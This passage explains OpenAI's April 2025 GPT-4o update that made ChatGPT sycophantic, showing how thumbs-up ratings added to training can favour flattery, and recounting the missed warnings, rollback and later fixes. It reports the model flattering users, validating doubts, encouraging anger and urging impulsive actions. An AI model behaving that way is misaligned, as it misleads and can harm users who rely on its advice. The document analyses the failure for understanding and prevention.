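The flattering ChatGPT update mentioned earlier changed GPT-4o, then the service's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. It also validated users' doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), which explained how the update went wrong.

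OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. The main training signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, so training favours honesty. If users' ratings add 0.3 to the honest answer and 0.6 to the flattering one, the totals become 1.0 and 1.1, and training favours flattery. Every rating may sincerely express what a user liked, but a thumbs-up records the user's reaction before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

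Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update and later called that the wrong decision. As in the Dutch case, what the people involved noticed didn't change the outcome in time.

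Written feedback helped to correct the model's flattery. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Unlike a thumbs-down, a post with a screenshot shows what the model said and why it was harmful.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when ratings and test results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers in its own targeted tests had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%.

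Some users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner so much that OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days, before retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Their protest was also user feedback, and it conflicted with the earlier complaints in April. OpenAI couldn't have worked out which group to follow by counting complaints.

The case is good evidence that approval ratings can help make a model worse, because OpenAI trained the model, had the data, and reached that conclusion against its own interest. It is much weaker evidence of how much the ratings mattered, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI's account doesn't compare the same update with and without the ratings.
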